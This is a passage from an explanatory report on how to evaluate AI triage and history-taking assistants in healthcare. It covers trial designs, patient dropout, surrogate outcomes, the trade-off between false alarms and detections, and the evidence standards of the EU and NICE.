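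4. **Keep people in their original group.** Someone who ignored the advice, or never finished the questions, still belongs to the group that received the assistant.

ESTEEM recruited 21,000 patients at 42 practices and counted their contacts with primary care over 28 days. Nurse triage could help make GPs more available, but both kinds of triage increased the total number of contacts. Only 12% of patients in the nurse group had just one contact. Part of the increase was inevitable because the total included the triage call itself. But if the researchers had counted only first-day contacts, they could have mistaken postponed work for saved work. *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* adds that ESTEEM found no evidence of lower costs for the National Health Service.

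The same approach works for services that mainly give advice. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of telephone consultations for fever or gastroenteritis* describes a planned trial of about 2,880 patients at six French emergency call centres. The trial enrols people when they call outside normal hours. A call-centre doctor can then give advice, and even prescribe by telephone, to avoid a visit in person. A study that enrolled patients at a clinic would miss everyone who avoided a visit because of the advice.

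Such comparisons are less common than they should be. *Uses of Virtual Care in Primary Care*, a review that included 14 studies of triage, found that their designs often did not allow a direct comparison between virtual and in-person care.

#### People who leave before the end

Many people never finish an automated interview. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared two versions of a public triage website made by their employer, Infermedica. One version is a questionnaire, and the other adds a language model so people can describe their symptoms in conversation. Both use the same software to work out how urgent the problem is.

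Among people who answered a survey afterwards, 34.3% of those who used the conversation intended to follow its advice, compared with 29.2% of those who used the questionnaire. But users chose which version to try, and the study included only completed interviews. About 54% of people who started the conversation finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Of those who finished, 31.2% answered the survey after the conversation and 5.9% after the questionnaire.

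The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but not for patience or how ill people felt. More than 14,000 people left the conversation before it gave any advice, and some may have been too unwell to continue. The difference in intentions is therefore weak evidence of which version would do more good if a health service gave it to everyone.

Even people who finish may not do what the tool recommends. Of 339 survey respondents whom the conversational version had advised to call an ambulance, only 39 intended to follow the advice. If researchers running a trial assumed that patients followed the tool's advice, they would misestimate both its benefits and its harms.

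Patients who leave the chat early also dilute the effect of a questioning assistant. If only half of the patients in the hypothetical example completed the chat, and they benefited as much as before, the overall benefit would halve to 0.15 points and the trial would need about 132,000 patients per group before accounting for clustering. Excluding those who did not finish would make the benefit look bigger but undo the balance that randomisation created. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* recommends reporting how many people complete the interview, including by age, preferred language and access to digital devices.

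### Trial designs that help

The AMIE clinic study did not compare conversational AI with standard clinical practice, but Google plans to do so in a randomised study with Included Health, a US provider of virtual care. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026), which announced the study in February, did not give a main measure or the number of patients.

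A trial like this can show whether patients do better when a service uses AI, but it may not show which part of the service was responsible for any improvement, or what went wrong if there was none. Researchers can answer narrower questions with other study designs, each of which has its own assumptions.

#### Randomising whether the clinician sees the summary

In this design, every patient talks to the assistant, but the clinician receives the summary for only a random half of them. Everyone has had the same conversation, so a difference between the groups shows what the summary added to the visit. Patients need not know which group they are in, so the chatbot's novelty cannot explain a difference in their ratings. Researchers can also randomise individual patients, which avoids most of the design effect.

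The design assumes that clinicians do not change their habits after reading other patients' summaries. It also misses any benefit that reaches the clinician through the patient, who may describe a headache better after answering 20 questions about it, whether or not the doctor sees a summary. Staff would have to pass on urgent danger signs in both groups, because hiding them would be wrong, so the trial could measure only the value of the less urgent information.

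In 16 visits in the AMIE study, the clinician had no chance to read the summary. These visits can't replace a randomly chosen half in which the summary is withheld, because patients who chatted shortly before their appointment may have left less time for the summary to arrive and may also have had more urgent problems.

#### Comparing the assistant with a short form

A short form that asks patients what they want to discuss costs almost nothing. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* suggests giving clinicians such a form when they would receive the AI's summary. Comparing the two would show whether the AI's questions add anything to the form, which the PreA trial could not show.

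There is good reason to expect a simple alternative to do fairly well. The same article describes a study of 20 family doctors and 224 patients. When doctors asked whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to discuss, fewer concerns went unaddressed than in earlier visits, and the visits did not take longer.

In a study by Marecka and colleagues, people who used the conversational version reported a history of stressful situations in 13.3% of interviews, compared with 1% for the questionnaire. The researchers think this was probably because only the conversational version asked an open question about recent changes in the person's life. A paper form could ask the same question.

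Comparing the assistant with a form is fair only if clinicians are as likely to read the form as the assistant's summary. It also takes more patients than comparing the assistant with no form, because the expected difference is smaller. If the form reduced missed or unused facts from 10% to 9% and the assistant reduced them to 7%, the trial would need about 2,900 patients per group instead of 1,350, before adjusting for clustering.

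#### Introducing the tool in stages

In a staggered roll-out, or stepped-wedge trial, clinics start using the tool in random order until all of them have it. Researchers compare each clinic with itself before it started, and with clinics that are still waiting. Managers can learn from this what happens when a service adopts the tool along with the necessary training and reorganisation. This design also suits a health system that has already decided to install the tool everywhere but cannot do so at once.

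More clinics use the tool in the later months, so researchers have to separate its effect from other changes over time, such as winter infections. They assume that these trends affect all the clinics similarly. They also have to allow for staff improving with practice. If the developer updates the model halfway through, only the clinics that started early will have used the old version, which makes the result harder to interpret.

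A crossover trial, in which each clinic switches between using and not using the tool, may suit triage software that staff can easily turn off. The design is valid only if one period does not affect the next, which would not be true if patients whom the assistant sent home one week came back the following week.

#### Tracing the steps in between

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a tool's effect passes through one step, such as a more complete history. Agweyu and colleagues write that in the earlier Nairobi study, AI Consult improved documentation and adherence to clinical standards, which led to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

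The tool may plausibly have reduced errors by improving the notes, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that errors fell. A mediation analysis has to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the notes and the errors, and randomising who had the tool does not guarantee this. For example, a careful clinician may both write fuller notes and make fewer mistakes, so the notes could seem to prevent errors that the clinician's care prevented. Reviewers also judged the errors from the notes.

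The same caution applies to multiplying the steps in the hypothetical example, because the calculation assumes that the facts clinicians act on are as useful as the figure for the last step implies. If clinicians mostly acted on minor facts and ignored the important ones, the real benefit would be smaller. Mediation analysis is more useful for finding where a benefit is lost than for proving that it exists.

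#### Studying patients at high risk

A trial needs far fewer patients if bad outcomes are common. Suppose 10% of a high-risk group would have a bad outcome without the assistant, and the assistant reduces this to 8.5%, the same proportional reduction as in the main example. The trial would need about 5,900 patients per group before adjusting for clustering, compared with 31,700 in that example.

This shows only whether the tool helps high-risk patients, and it assumes that those patients will use it. In the AMIE study, 39% of participants said they were 50 or older, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits in the same period. Participants had to use a computer or similar device rather than a phone, which may have kept some older people out.

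Researchers also have to identify the high-risk patients before the assistant questions them, for instance from their age and existing prescriptions. If researchers relied on the answers the assistant collected, they would find more high-risk patients in the group that used it, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

#### Following patients through linked records

Linked records from GPs, hospitals, ambulance services and death registers let researchers follow people who never came to the clinic, without depending on anyone to answer the telephone. The Kenyan team relied on calls and lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. These are small shares, but each group had only about 100 treatment failures, so the missing patients could have somewhat influenced the result.

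*Effectiveness of Multidisciplinary "Case Management" Approaches to the Management of Patients* used linked records to follow 1,183 people who often called ambulances. Within six months, 10.5% of those who received coordinated care had died, compared with 14.1% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was not randomised, and linking records does not make the groups comparable. Its main measure combined deaths, emergency admissions, emergency department visits and ambulance calls. About 95% of each group had at least one of these, so an improvement would have been very hard to detect on this measure.

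*Randomised feasibility study of prehospital recognition and antibiotics for emergency patients* randomised patients with suspected sepsis. According to routine records, 21 of 62 patients in the treatment group and 11 of 52 in the other group died within 90 days. Even though deaths were common, 114 patients were too few to tell whether the difference was more than chance.

Records show people's contact with services rather than their health, so someone who recovers at home and someone who suffers there without seeking help can look identical. If visits fall after a triage assistant arrives, it could have reassured people who did not need care or discouraged people who did. Researchers can distinguish these by also telephoning a random sample of the people the assistant advised to stay at home.

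## When good information is enough evidence

A trial may need tens of thousands of patients to show whether a questioning assistant improves health, so hospitals will have to decide about most such tools without a trial. Medical tests raise the same difficulty. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012) calls randomised trials the gold standard but notes that researchers rarely run them for diagnostic tests and more often study accuracy instead. Evidence of accuracy is sometimes enough to decide whether to use a test.

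### The same patients and a treatment that works

Lord, Irwig and Simes explained in a 2006 article in *Annals of Internal Medicine* when accuracy studies are enough to judge a new test. If trials have shown that a treatment helps the patients an existing test identifies, and the new test identifies the same kind of patient, those trials still apply and accuracy studies are enough. The new test can then replace the old one without an outcome trial if it finds about as many of the cases and is either safer or raises fewer false alarms.

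A more sensitive test also finds people the old one missed. Morgenstern (2018), in *Evidence for Diagnostic Tests*, summarises the article's warning that such a test may be detecting "a new spectrum of disease". The extra people may be less ill than those in the treatment trials, so they may benefit less from treatment while facing the same side effects. Lord, Irwig and Simes would wait for a randomised trial of treatment in these patients, unless there is good reason to believe they have the same disease as the others or that treatment works about equally well in mild and severe cases.

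In *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues give the example of blood clots in the lungs. CT scans can detect milder cases than an older scan that compares the flow of air and blood. Treatment with blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, so a patient whose small clot would have dissolved anyway could be worse off after a correct diagnosis. An AI assistant that asked every patient about calf pain and breathlessness could have the same effect by leading to more scans.

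Evaluators can reduce this problem by defining a case as someone who would benefit from treatment. *Target practice* (Lord, Staub and colleagues, 2011) discusses narrowing of the carotid arteries, which supply the brain. Surgery clearly helps only when the artery is 70% to 99% narrowed, so a useful accuracy study would measure how well a test identifies patients in that range, rather than those with any narrowing. For a triage assistant, a case could be a patient who needed treatment that day.

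An AI assistant's summaries need evidence that clinicians act on them appropriately, as well as evidence that they are accurate and that treatment works. Appropriate action is easier to assume with an established test. Doctors usually have a settled response to a positive scan for a clot, but they may skim an assistant's summary or disagree with it.

### What makes a surrogate valid

Researchers who cannot measure patients' health often measure whether a test changed what doctors did. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, point out that this measure is informative only if the change in care is a valid surrogate for a benefit to the patient. Such studies often do not discuss this limitation.

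A surrogate is valid only if improving it improves health. A correlation between the two is not enough. Suppose half of a clinic's officers are careful and half are hurried, and both groups see the same number of patients. The careful officers write full notes and treatment fails for 1% of their patients, while the hurried officers write short notes and treatment fails for 3% of theirs. Comparing the notes with the results would show that better notes go with better health.

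The clinic then installs software that helps every officer write full notes. If the hurried officers examine and treat patients exactly as before, treatment still fails for 2% of patients overall, even though all the notes are now good. Good notes used to be a sign of careful work, but now hurried officers produce them too.

A surrogate can also mislead because it leaves out some of a tool's effects. Software might improve prescribing but make each visit longer, so other patients wait longer. A study that counted only correct prescriptions would show the benefit but not the delay.

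Giving a blood thinner to someone with a large clot in the lung is a good surrogate for patient outcomes, because there is strong evidence that the treatment prevents deaths. The number of tests ordered is a poor surrogate, because an extra test may or may not be needed. Ratings of notes are in between. In the Kenyan trial, AI Consult clearly improved the ratings, but its effect on treatment failure was too uncertain to show whether better notes led to better health.

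The most direct way to check a surrogate is to collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and patients' health, and see whether larger improvements in one came with larger improvements in the other. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, a study of rules that help doctors estimate how likely a diagnosis is, cites such an analysis. In a large sample of randomised trials of diagnostic tests, effects on further tests and treatments did not correlate with effects on patients' health.

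This is discouraging for developers who offer changed decisions as proof of benefit. However, many trials are too small to measure health effects precisely, which would make any real correlation look weaker than it is. The strength of the link probably also varies between tests. The finding is a good reason to check the link for each kind of decision, but not to dismiss every process measure.

### How many false alarms one detection is worth

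Even when treatment works, a more sensitive tool can do more harm than good if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose 20 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a serious condition, and the clinic is considering a new tool that would raise sensitivity from 70% to 80% but lower specificity from 95% to 92%.

| Result per 1,000 patients | Current tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 14 | 16 |
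| Ill patients missed | 6 | 4 |
| False alarms | 49 | 78.4 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 22% | 17% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 94.5% | 91.8% |

The new tool finds two more ill patients and raises about 29 more false alarms. Its overall accuracy is lower, but accuracy gives equal weight to false alarms and missed illnesses, so it cannot show which tool is better for patients.

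Let B be the average benefit of detecting one ill patient and H the average harm of one false alarm. The new tool is better only if the benefit of the two extra detections exceeds the harm of the extra false alarms:

2 × B > 29.4 × H

Dividing both sides by 29.4 and by B gives:

H ÷ B < 2 ÷ 29.4, or about 0.068

So the new tool helps only if the harm from one false alarm is less than about 7% of the benefit from one true detection. The tool is probably worth having if it detects heart attacks and a false alarm leads to a quick blood test, but probably not if it detects a slow-growing condition and a false alarm leads to a surgical biopsy. A false alarm can also harm someone else, such as a patient who waits longer because an urgent appointment was filled unnecessarily.

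#### The same tool in another clinic

The break-even point depends heavily on how common the condition is. The general formula is:

H ÷ B < [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [gain in sensitivity ÷ loss of specificity]

If 10% of patients were ill, as might happen in an emergency department, a false alarm could do up to 37% as much harm as a detection does good before replacing the tool became harmful overall. If only 0.5% were ill, the limit would be 1.7%. Replacing the tool could therefore be sensible in a hospital and harmful in general practice, even if sensitivity and specificity were the same in both places. They often differ, because patients in general practice tend to come earlier, with vaguer symptoms.

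McKinney and colleagues describe a formal version of this reasoning called decision curve analysis. It expresses the balance of harm and benefit as the lowest probability of disease at which a clinician would act. In the example, about 6.4% of the additional patients the new tool flags are ill (2 out of 31.4). A clinician who would investigate anyone with at least a 5% chance of the condition should therefore prefer the new tool, while one who would investigate only at 10% or more should keep the current one. McKinney and colleagues consider the method most useful when a model's output leads directly to a clinical action.

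#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation gives the extra detections the same value as the others. If they are milder cases that benefit half as much from treatment, the limit falls from about 7% to 3.4%. If treatment doesn't help them at all, the new tool only adds harm.

It also assumes that clinicians respond to both tools in the same way. If they act on 80% of the current tool's warnings, 11.2 of the 14 ill patients it flags get the right care. More of the new tool's warnings are false, so clinicians might ignore more of them. If they acted on only 70%, 11.2 of the 16 ill patients it flags would get the right care. The gain would disappear, and clinicians would still be acting on more false alarms than before.

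### Applying the conditions to AI tools

#### A question about drug allergies

An AI assistant that asks patients about drug allergies and shows the answers to the doctor before any prescription is close to the ideal case for judging a tool by its accuracy. A patient who once had a severe reaction to penicillin faces the same risk whether a nurse or a chatbot asked about it. Doctors already know that such a patient should normally receive a different drug, and a trial that hid the answer from half of the doctors would be unethical.

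Evaluators would still have to check that the assistant finds as many serious allergies as the clinic's usual questions, and that the warning reaches the doctor in time. They should also look at any extra allergies it finds, because many people who believe they are allergic to penicillin can take it safely. If the assistant records every vague memory of a childhood rash as an allergy, doctors may avoid the best antibiotic for people who could have had it. The extra patients it flags would then be unlike those who benefit from the warning, and recording what patients say accurately would not be enough evidence.

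#### A broad list of diagnoses in primary care

Relying on accuracy is much harder to justify for a tool that lists possible diagnoses for any complaint. Each disease has its own treatment and its own balance between detections and false alarms, so there is no single level of accuracy at which the list's benefits equal its harms. The list may correctly include a cold that needs no treatment, along with a wrong diagnosis that leads to an unnecessary scan.

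Clinicians also have no agreed way to respond to an item in the list. For example, the Nigerian health workers added anaemia tests after the AI's advice, and nearly all were negative. A developer could make a narrower claim, such as that the tool identifies patients who need an ultrasound scan for a clot in the leg, and support it with an accuracy study and existing evidence on treatment. For the list as a whole, a hospital needs at least a comparison of what clinicians do with and without it, and some evidence that the changes help patients.

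#### A triage assistant that may send patients home

A triage assistant that sends more people home meets the condition for a test with fewer false alarms only if its sensitivity is about as good as that of the existing triage. That can be hard to show, because serious illness is so rare in general practice that even a large study may include few cases. In a study of 1,000 patients like those in the worked example, the difference between 70% and 80% sensitivity would be two seriously ill patients.

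In the same example, a service that made the opposite switch, from the more sensitive tool to the less sensitive one, would avoid about 29 unnecessary urgent appointments per 1,000 patients but miss two more seriously ill people. This would be worthwhile only if the benefit of avoiding one appointment were more than about 7% of the harm of missing one seriously ill person. That is hard to believe when the illness is a heart attack or sepsis.

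A patient whom a tool sends home also doesn't see the clinician who might have noticed the mistake, so a tool that can do this needs evidence from following everyone who asked for help. The case for relying on accuracy is stronger if a clinician reviews every patient before they go home, provided the review is more than cursory.

### European and British evidence rules

The EU's rules fall between the information standard and the outcome standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) governs medical devices. Its version of 1 January 2026 defines clinical benefit as a device's positive effect on a person's health, expressed as a meaningful and measurable outcome that matters to patients, which can relate to diagnosis. The definition also includes "a positive impact on patient management or public health".

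A developer can therefore claim a clinical benefit without showing that patients live longer or recover faster. Leading doctors to order the right scan sooner, for example, could count as a benefit to patient management. But the effect has to be positive, so showing that doctors changed their plans should not be enough. Someone still has to show that the new plans were better, which again raises the question of whether the change is a valid surrogate. The definition does not mention patient experience separately, so it is less clear whether a more pleasant visit would qualify.

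#### NICE's standards for digital tools

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) is a set of voluntary standards for people who decide whether to buy digital tools and for the companies that sell them. As of 2026, the latest version NICE listed was the August 2022 update.

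NICE sorts tools into tiers by risk. The lowest tier, A, includes software that only manages staffing or other resources. It also includes prescribing systems, but only if they give no advice about individual patients and do not warn when a drug would be unsafe for someone, for example because of an allergy. Triage software that uses patients' symptoms or affects their access to care is in tier C, where companies have to provide evidence of effectiveness.

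Within tier C, NICE distinguishes tools that "inform" care from those that "drive" it. A tool informs care if it passes on information for a professional to review later. For these tools, NICE accepts real-world evaluations of usefulness or, if the tool is diagnostic, accuracy studies. A tool that helps with diagnosis or triage drives care, even though a clinician makes the decision. NICE then looks for at least one high-quality study in a setting relevant to the UK, which can show an improvement in patients' health, accuracy or time to diagnosis.

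NICE says that accuracy alone does not demonstrate the clinical usefulness of a tool that drives a diagnosis. The company may need to link the tool's accuracy to existing studies of what happens to patients after such a diagnosis, including studies of other technologies. This is much the same reasoning as in Lord, Irwig and Simes. NICE also accepts less uncertainty about a tool's performance when an accurate and timely decision is vital to prevent death or lasting disability.

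Companies in every tier should show that their product has worked in a British pilot. For AI, this may include running the tool in "silent mode", where it processes local patients' data but nobody uses its output. This can reveal that the tool is less accurate in a new hospital, but not how clinicians would respond to it. The company and the buyer should also agree on how to monitor changes in performance after an update.

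These standards may soon change, as NICE expects to update them after the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, has carried out its programme for software and AI. A commission set up to advise on the rules published its recommendations in September 2026, and the government has accepted all 44, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. The commission's chairs wrote in the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that any technology, including AI, "has to prove its worth", and called for evidence of benefits, safety and downstream consequences.

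### The cost of waiting and the cost of a bad tool

A hospital that waits for an outcome trial may deprive patients of a useful tool. Scaled to a year's visits at the Kenyan company's clinics, the trial's confidence interval ranges from about 5,200 fewer treatment failures to 400 more. The result was not statistically significant, but the company could reasonably keep using AI Consult given that range and because the tool costs little to run.

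However, the trial could not rule out a change in deaths, which were rare. The range of plausible effects was also much wider before the trial. A hospital considering an untested tool faces a similarly wide range, and a good accuracy score narrows it less than the hospital might hope.

A useless tool still wastes clinicians' time. Spending 15 seconds reading its message at each of 400,000 visits a year adds up to nearly 1,700 hours. A harmful tool can be worse than its average effect suggests if nobody notices the harm. Doctors will probably hear about a patient who reacts to a drug at the clinic, but they may never learn that someone sent home because of the software died in another town.

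A hospital can reasonably require less evidence before using a tool when a clinician sees every patient, mistakes are likely to be noticed and the tool is easy to switch off. It should require stronger evidence first when a mistake could be fatal and no one would see it happen. A hospital could therefore start using an assistant that records allergies after checking its accuracy and running a short pilot, but should not let software send patients home on the same evidence.

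#### Using a tool while collecting evidence

For cases in between, NICE's *HealthTech programme manual* allows it to recommend a promising technology for use while the company collects more evidence. NICE publishes a plan listing the uncertainties the company needs to resolve. It contacts the company after six months, can ask for a progress report after a year and then expects a report every year. It can withdraw the recommendation if safety concerns arise, if the company stops collecting evidence or if the planned evidence will not answer the essential questions.

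The manual also covers measures of how well a technology performs a task. How far NICE can use these to estimate value for money probably depends on how well they predict effects on health or resource use. So collecting more accuracy scores during the trial period will not be enough if the main uncertainty is whether accuracy helps anyone.

Early adoption can make a tool harder to evaluate, because once every clinic uses it, researchers have no comparison group. Introducing the tool to clinics in stages, in random order, avoids this problem.

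Researchers can also focus on the patients for whom the choice of tool matters. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* concerns trials that give everyone both tests and randomise only those whose results differ. In the worked example, if the new tool flags everyone the current one flags, the two disagree about only 31 of the 1,000 patients. The other 969 would get the same care either way, so including them in the comparison would increase its cost and add almost no information.

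Half of the 31 would receive the care the new tool suggests, and the other half would receive the care the current tool suggests. This would test whether the benefit of finding the extra cases outweighs the harm from the extra false alarms. Researchers would still have to screen many patients to find enough disagreements, and they could not ethically ignore a warning of an immediate danger such as a heart attack. The design is better suited to less urgent questions, such as whether a patient with mild symptoms should have a scan this week or wait to see if the symptoms pass.
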